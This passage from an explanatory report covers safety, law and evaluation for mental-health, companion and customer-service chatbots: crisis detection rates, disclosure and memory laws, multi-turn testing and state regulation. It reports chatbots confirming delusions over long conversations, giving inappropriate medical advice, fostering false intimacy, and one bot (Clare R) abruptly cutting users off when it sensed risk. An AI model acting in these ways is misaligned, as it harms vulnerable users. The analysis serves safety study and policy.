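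The audit also left out any veiled reference to suicide that both the searching model and the classifier missed, because no psychologist saw it. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their figure a lower bound. A company can estimate how many cases were missed by having clinicians read a random sample of conversations that neither system flagged. The sample has to be large, because even if 3,000 conversations contained no missed case, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 missed cases in a million conversations.

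Raw counts from a classifier can overstate how many people are in danger. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are in danger, the share that OpenAI estimated. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people in danger and almost 10,000 who aren't, so only about 12% of its flags would be right. When Moore and colleagues checked their own labels by hand, 69 of the 81 messages marked as suicidal were labelled correctly, but only 82 of the 133 marked as violent were. A company that publishes a rate of distress should therefore say how many flagged conversations people checked and how many of those were flagged by mistake.

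A builder should also record what the chatbot did after it recognised a risk, since *DistressBench* found most of the problems at that stage. For each confirmed case, a clinician can note whether the chatbot asked about suicide, offered help that was available in the person's country, and stayed on the subject when the person tried to change it. For delusions and dependence, the reviewer needs to see weeks of one person's conversations, with consent, because a single reply isn't enough to show that a belief is growing or that the person has stopped mentioning friends.

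What happens to a person after the conversation is the hardest part to observe. A service can ask users a few days later whether they contacted anyone and how they are, but those worst off may be least likely to reply. The service should count silence after a crisis as an unknown outcome, because a user who stops writing may have recovered, found other help or died.

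## Disclosure, privacy, crisis handling and the law

Before people use a chatbot, its builder needs to tell them that they are talking to a machine, that it will estimate how they feel, and that it may store those estimates.

### Saying that the user is talking to a machine

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI by the start of the conversation. The main exception is when this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list customer support, complaints handling and AI companions as examples. They exempt human agents who properly review an AI's draft before sending it, so a company could give its staff a tool like Alibaba's without telling customers.

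US states differ on when a chatbot must disclose that it is AI. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), a mental health chatbot must do so before the first use, when the user returns after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. New York requires companion chatbots to disclose it at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and then every three hours, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). For adults, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human.

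A notice can correct the belief that a chatbot is human, but there is little evidence that it does more. About half of the chat logs in Moore and colleagues' study of delusions involved the idea that the AI was conscious. Those users already knew they were talking to an AI, so a reminder wouldn't have contradicted their belief. A reminder after three hours also comes too late for most conversations.

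A more useful notice would address the therapeutic misconception by listing what the service doesn't do, such as checking on people who stop writing. The notice also has to be true, so a service can't promise that nobody reads the messages if its staff review those that a crisis detector flags.

### Asking permission to infer and remember

Most people agree to terms of use without reading them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* doesn't count such agreement as consent when a therapist uses AI on a recorded session. The client must agree in writing to that specific use and can withdraw later. Few chatbots fall under this rule, but it is a good standard for any system that stores guesses about people's feelings.

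A chatbot's developer could separate three activities that terms of use usually combine. Interpreting a message is part of answering it, so the service only needs to explain it. Keeping notes for later conversations is optional, and the user should be able to refuse and still use the chatbot. Checking for signs of suicide risk is often a legal duty, so the service should explain it and say who may read a flagged message.

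The best time for a chatbot to ask whether it may remember something is just after the user has shared it. When the student describes the unpaid rent, the chatbot could ask, "Would you like me to remember this for next time?" This is easier for her to judge than a general policy on her first visit.

### Letting users see, correct and delete a profile

Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people the right to see, correct and often delete the personal data that a company holds about them, which generally includes what the company has inferred about them. In the US, these rights vary by state. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 chatbots and found only two studies that reported users' rights to access and delete their data.

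A profile page should show each entry with its date and the message it came from, and mark whether the user said it or the system inferred it. If a student finds the entry "Prefers to handle problems alone", she should be able to see that it came from her message "I'll deal with it myself", and change or delete it.

Deleting an inferred trait from a user's profile may not remove it from the system, because a summary or search index may also contain it. If the old conversation remains, the system may infer the trait again the next time it updates the profile. The builder should therefore delete every copy and either delete the source message or record that the system must not draw that inference again.

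Nobody seems to have tested whether letting users see their profiles reduces mistakes or distress. A user who reads "possible suicidal thoughts" in her profile might feel watched, so developers should test the wording on users before release.

Two new laws restrict chatbot memory for children. From July 2027, California will require companion chatbots to switch off persistent memory by default, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). New York's stricter rule starts in January 2027. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars a chatbot from using anything a child said about their health or personal life in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. This makes false intimacy harder to create, but the text has no exception for safety, so if a 16-year-old mentions a suicide plan on Monday, the chatbot apparently can't take it into account on Tuesday.

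### Who else can read the conversation

Olisaeloka and colleagues point out that users may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts more freely than they would tell a person. Warm questions encourage personal answers, and nothing on the screen reminds users that engineers, contractors and reviewers may be able to read what they write. One of the chatbots in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review was designed to keep all data on the user's own device. This protects privacy well, but it also prevents staff from finding crises the chatbot missed.

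The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health providers, insurers and their contractors, but not most consumer apps. Utah has partly filled this gap by barring makers of mental health chatbots from selling users' messages or sharing them with third parties. Makers may share identifiable health information with a contractor that helps run the chatbot, but both must then follow the federal privacy rules.

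Utah also limits advertising in mental health chatbots. A company may show labelled advertisements if it discloses any sponsorship, but it can't use what someone wrote to choose the product or how to present it. For example, an app could show every user the same mattress advertisement, but couldn't show it to someone because she wrote that she can't sleep. It is less clear whether this protects people who confide in ChatGPT, because the law covers only chatbots whose conversations resemble therapy and which a reasonable person would believe can help manage a mental health condition.

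Chats can also be used as evidence in court. Since *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), US federal courts have protected what patients tell a licensed psychotherapist in confidence. Chatbots aren't licensed, so users should assume that a court could order the company to hand over their conversations. In 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. A company therefore can't promise that it will always delete chats immediately.

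Storing inferences about a user's mental state adds a risk. In a custody dispute, a lawyer could present a note such as "possibly unstable" as if it were a clinical finding, though it may be based on one sarcastic message. The surest protection is not to store such notes.

### Testing whole conversations before release

Testing a chatbot with a single prompt can show whether it names a crisis line when a user mentions suicide, but not how it behaves after three weeks of agreeing with that user. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that testers should score every turn of a conversation, because harm often builds gradually. They cite research in which chatbots usually began to talk about a relationship with the user only after the second turn, then did so increasingly.

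Their article reports no new experiment, but companies' own tests support its argument. In October 2025, OpenAI published results from 40-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

Scoring each turn also shows where a conversation started to go wrong. Psychosis-bench, described by Morrin and colleagues, tests chatbots in 12-turn scenarios. Another model scores each reply from 0 to 2 on how far it confirms a delusion and, separately, on how far it enables harm. It also records when the chatbot offers help. A chatbot that encourages a delusion at turn 4 and recommends a doctor at turn 12 would pass a test that scored only its last message.

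Even 40 turns is short, since harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. A builder can partly make up for this by testing the same message in different positions. For the student's "There's no point, nobody can do anything", there could be four versions:

1. It opens the first conversation.
2. It comes after ten turns about the rent.
3. It comes after 40 turns.
4. It opens a new conversation, with three weeks of complaints in the memory profile.

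If the chatbot asks about suicide only in the first version, the length of the conversation or the profile is probably interfering.

Simulated patients make such tests affordable. Developers may train on published scenarios and improve the score without making the chatbot safer, so test builders should keep some scenarios private and replace them regularly. They should also check the simulated patients against real conversations from consenting users, because a model playing a depressed person may describe feelings far more clearly than a depressed person would.

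Several clinicians should rate each conversation in a sample. The 27 clinicians in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study agreed only moderately about which replies were concerning, so a single clinician's approval means little. When raters disagree, the builder should look at their reasons before averaging the scores.

Raters cannot tell from a transcript how the chatbot affected the person, because two people may write the same words while one is calm and the other is close to a crisis. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue, and then finding out how they slept. A small pilot could collect this information before release.

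### Which safeguards developers use

Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025 on 21 purpose-built chatbots, all of which generated at least some of their replies. The developers' most common safeguards were training on selected data (12 chatbots) and careful prompts (9). Only two studies formally monitored harmful events, and none defined what would count as one.

The most thorough technical design belonged to a version of Woebot that used a language model. It handled each message in four steps:

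1. A classifier screened the user's message for inappropriate requests.
2. The system looked for relevant material in a library of approved content.
3. A language model wrote a reply with the help of that material.
4. Further classifiers checked the reply for hate, sexual violence and self-harm before the user saw it.

Its developers first tested it with up to 42 invented users and found no violations of their rules. In the trial that followed, they recorded four undesired replies, including one that endorsed being hungover, but no serious harm.

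Therabot relied more on people. Clinicians supervised every reply in its trial and stepped in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice. Such supervision catches errors, but no service with a million users could afford it. HopeBot, which depended mainly on prompts, gave generic reassurance in response to simulated suicidal messages.

Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that chatbots with several layers of protection did better than those with simple protections. This is plausible, but the review can't show how much each layer adds, because the studies differed in many other ways and few looked for harm systematically. If nobody monitors a chatbot, any harm it causes will go unrecorded. Five of the studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so they provide little evidence of how well the crisis procedures worked.

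### How many crisis alerts are real

The previous section's imaginary detector catches 90% of people in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. How many of its alerts are right depends on how common crises are. Let *p* be the share of users in crisis, *s* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags:

share of alerts that are right = *p s* / (*p s* + (1 − *p*) *f*)

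The same detector would do very differently in different products. The shares of users in crisis here are illustrative, and the counts are per million users:

| Product | Users in crisis | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service bot (0.01% in crisis) | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| General-purpose chatbot (0.15%) | 1,500 | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
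| Therapy app (5%) | 50,000 | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |

If the general-purpose chatbot had a million users a week and a trained reviewer spent 15 minutes on each alert, the 11,335 alerts would take about 2,830 hours to review, or the work of about 95 people reviewing for 30 hours a week each. Nearly 2,500 of those hours would go on false alarms. On average, 17 reviewers would have to be working at any moment, and more at busy times.

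Detecting 99% of the people in crisis would hardly change the share of alerts that are correct, which would be 13%. Lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 57% and cut the total to about 2,350 alerts.

The chatbot can reduce false alarms by asking flagged users whether they are thinking of suicide. Suppose the system uses their answers to pass on 80% of the real cases and 10% of the false alarms. Reviewers would then receive about 2,080 alerts, just over half of them real cases, and 17 or 18 people could handle them. But 270 people in crisis would no longer reach a reviewer, on top of the 150 whom the detector missed. Some people deny suicidal thoughts when asked, so the chatbot should show a helpline to every flagged user, whatever they answer.

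### Choosing between a helpline and a person

When 12% of alerts are right, about seven people who aren't in crisis get the same response as each person who is. Showing all eight a helpline is clearly worthwhile, because the seven lose almost nothing. Sending the police to all eight would mean seven frightening visits, and people who heard about them might stop telling the chatbot anything. The response should therefore become more intrusive only as the evidence gets stronger:

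| What the system knows | Response | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The detector has flagged a message | Ask directly about suicide, show a local helpline and keep talking | A moment of awkwardness |
| The user says she is thinking of suicide | Offer to connect her to a crisis line now, and ask if someone can be with her | Little, since she can decline |
| She describes a plan or has the means | Have a trained person read the conversation and join it within minutes | A stranger reads something private |
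| That person judges the danger immediate | Call emergency services | An unwanted visit and lost trust |

A service without trained staff can't offer the third step and should say so. It can still make the second step easy with a button that calls or messages the crisis line. The builder should record how many people use the button, because people who are shown a number may not call it.

The chatbot should also keep talking while it makes the referral. Clare R, one of the chatbots in the review, blocked further use of the app when it detected a safety concern. Morrin and colleagues compare such abrupt endings to a therapist walking out of the room. They cite evidence that imposed endings in psychotherapy are associated with worse outcomes, and that people often improve during contact with a crisis line. A person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts could easily take a chatbot's refusal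 to continue as rejection, though neither finding proves that such a refusal does harm.

Most US laws on companion chatbots require a referral to crisis services and leave any further response to the company. New York, for example, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and a notice pointing to services such as the 988 crisis line, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). Oregon also requires the provider to intervene again, in a way based on clinical practice, if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

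Under California's new rules for children, according to Eichen and Leong, a company that judges a child to be in real and immediate danger of suicide must either alert a linked parent or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line such as 988. A parent can take away pills or sit with the child all night, which a helpline can't do. But sometimes the parent is the cause of the child's distress, so a company that always notifies parents may put some children in more danger.

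From July 2027, companies must also report to California each year how many crisis referrals they made. If most alerts are false alarms, this number will depend more on how sensitive the detectors are than on how many users were in danger.

### State laws on AI therapy

Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Congress has done little to regulate AI. Most US rules for chatbots therefore come from the states, and the strictest apply to purpose-built therapy chatbots.

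Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and companies can't offer it to the public through AI. The Illinois General Assembly also bars those professionals from letting AI engage in therapeutic communication with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". Therapeutic communication includes offering empathy to a distressed client. A therapist in Illinois therefore can't use AI to infer a client's mood, but a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't offer therapy can infer its user's mood. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The law exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

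Nevada bans AI systems "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) also forbids providers to suggest, even implicitly, that their AI can give such care, with penalties of up to $15,000. Self-help products are exempt here too. Therapists may use AI for administration, such as scheduling and managing notes, but not in treating patients directly.

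Utah permits and regulates mental health chatbots. State law gives companies a defence against certain claims under Utah's professional licensing law if they file a safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development, how users can report harm, and how the company puts users' safety before profit. It must also explain how the company tests that its chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. Companies would find it very hard to show this for rare harms, because a trial of a few hundred people could easily miss them.

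Tobey and colleagues list five more states with laws on mental health chatbots: Delaware, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tennessee has barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals since 1 July 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

The Reason Foundation, a think tank, objects in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that such bans could deny people a safe and effective treatment. The trials of Therabot and Kai give some support to the claim of effectiveness, but they were too small and too selective to establish safety. Bans on purpose-built products may also backfire. Nevada's ban doesn't cover ChatGPT, because it isn't specifically programmed for therapy, so people are left with the kind of chatbot that has had less clinical testing. Utah's approach seems better suited to the evidence,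 although nobody has shown that it reduces harm.

### State laws on companion chatbots

By September 2026, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Those in California, Hawaii and New York are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Tobey and colleagues found that all 12 require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to have a procedure for suicidal users. In California and Oregon, users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

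Companion chatbot laws can cover products that are not sold as companions. California's definition covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. Five of the other states cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with some exceptions.

The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) defines a system as a companion if it simulates a human relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A memory profile and a kind follow-up question could therefore help make an assistant a companion under this law.

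New York's chatbot law for children, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026, applies to almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation. Besides limiting memory, the law prohibits a chatbot from telling a child that it has human emotions, claiming a personal relationship, flattering the child or asking unprompted questions about the child's feelings (New York State Senate). These are among 12 categories of banned features (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

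New York's law will also affect adults, because companies must check that a user is an adult before offering features banned for children, and the user's own declaration isn't enough. Similarly, California will require companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections for children. Both laws therefore reduce some of adults' privacy to keep children safer, although New York requires at least one method of checking age that lets users stay anonymous or avoid showing government identification.

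Most customer service bots are exempt, but the exemptions have limits. California's exemption covers bots used only for customer service, and National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) describes a similar rule in Washington. New York's law on children exempts a service bot only if it can't respond on other topics. A broadband bot that will also discuss a customer's divorce could lose its exemption. Tobey and colleagues note that Hawaii's law has no exception for business use.

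### Medical regulators in the US and the UK

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulate software as a medical device when its maker intends it for a medical purpose. An app sold as a treatment for depression would normally qualify, while one sold for "everyday stress" might not, even if both gave identical replies. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid medical claims, though users still treat the product as therapy.

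Neither the FDA nor the MHRA seems to have complete rules for chatbots that write their own replies. In May 2026, Olisaeloka and colleagues wrote that the FDA was still considering how to oversee these chatbots. Its advisers had recommended monitoring after release, definitions of AI-specific harms, and a way to pass people in crisis to a human. The MHRA's guidance on digital mental health products covers reporting harm, but Olisaeloka and colleagues think it needs adapting for chatbots that act without supervision.

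### Reading emotions from text under EU law

The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition don't apply to systems that infer emotions from text alone. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explains that the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, meaning data about someone's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives systems that infer emotions from written text as an example of what the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools doesn't cover. A chatbot that infers exhaustion from the message "I'm exhausted" is therefore outside these rules, though data protection law still applies to what it stores.

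That changes if the system analyses how someone writes or speaks. Inferring emotion from keystrokes appears to count as biometric, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. A company may not use voice analysis to track the emotions of its own call-centre staff, except for medical or safety reasons. It may analyse customers' voices if it tells them. Such systems always count as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) transparency obligations*. The additional duties for high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines*.

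A phone bot that scores callers' anger should therefore stop when an employee joins the call, or it may start scoring the employee as well. For a text chatbot, it is simplest not to record typing speed or pauses. New York's definition of "emotional recognition algorithms", by contrast, expressly includes analysing text.

### Rights to a human agent

Customers have a right to speak to a person only in certain cases. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have let consumers ask for a person before they sign a contract if the seller uses a chatbot. EU data protection law lets people ask for human review of some fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as refusing a loan. Spain passed a broader customer service law in December 2025, which requires large companies to let customers ask for a person and gave those companies a year to adapt.

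### Which duties apply to which product

As of December 2026, the main duties for the three kinds of chatbot are:

| Duty | Customer service bot | Therapy app | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that it is AI | Yes in the EU, unless obvious. Most US companion laws exempt it | Yes in the EU and Utah, and in other states if it counts as a companion | Yes in the EU, unless obvious, and in US states where it counts as a companion |
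| Have a crisis procedure | Rarely required | Yes where it counts as a companion, and for Utah's legal defence | Yes where it counts as a companion |
| Obey limits on AI therapy | Only if it claims to offer care | Illinois and Nevada may ban it outright | It must not claim to be a therapist |
| Protect children (from 2027) | In New York, if it can discuss other topics | Yes in New York, and in most states with companion laws if it counts as one | The same as for a therapy app |
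| Meet medical device rules | No | Yes, if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat | Usually not, without a medical purpose |
| Offer a human agent | In EU financial services, and at large companies in Spain | No general duty | No general duty |

A chatbot's owner can be liable even when none of these laws covers the chatbot. Air Canada had to pay for its service bot's mistake under ordinary rules about careless statements. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under existing consumer protection laws. According to Levy, they accuse the company of breaking those laws by hurting children and deceiving adults.
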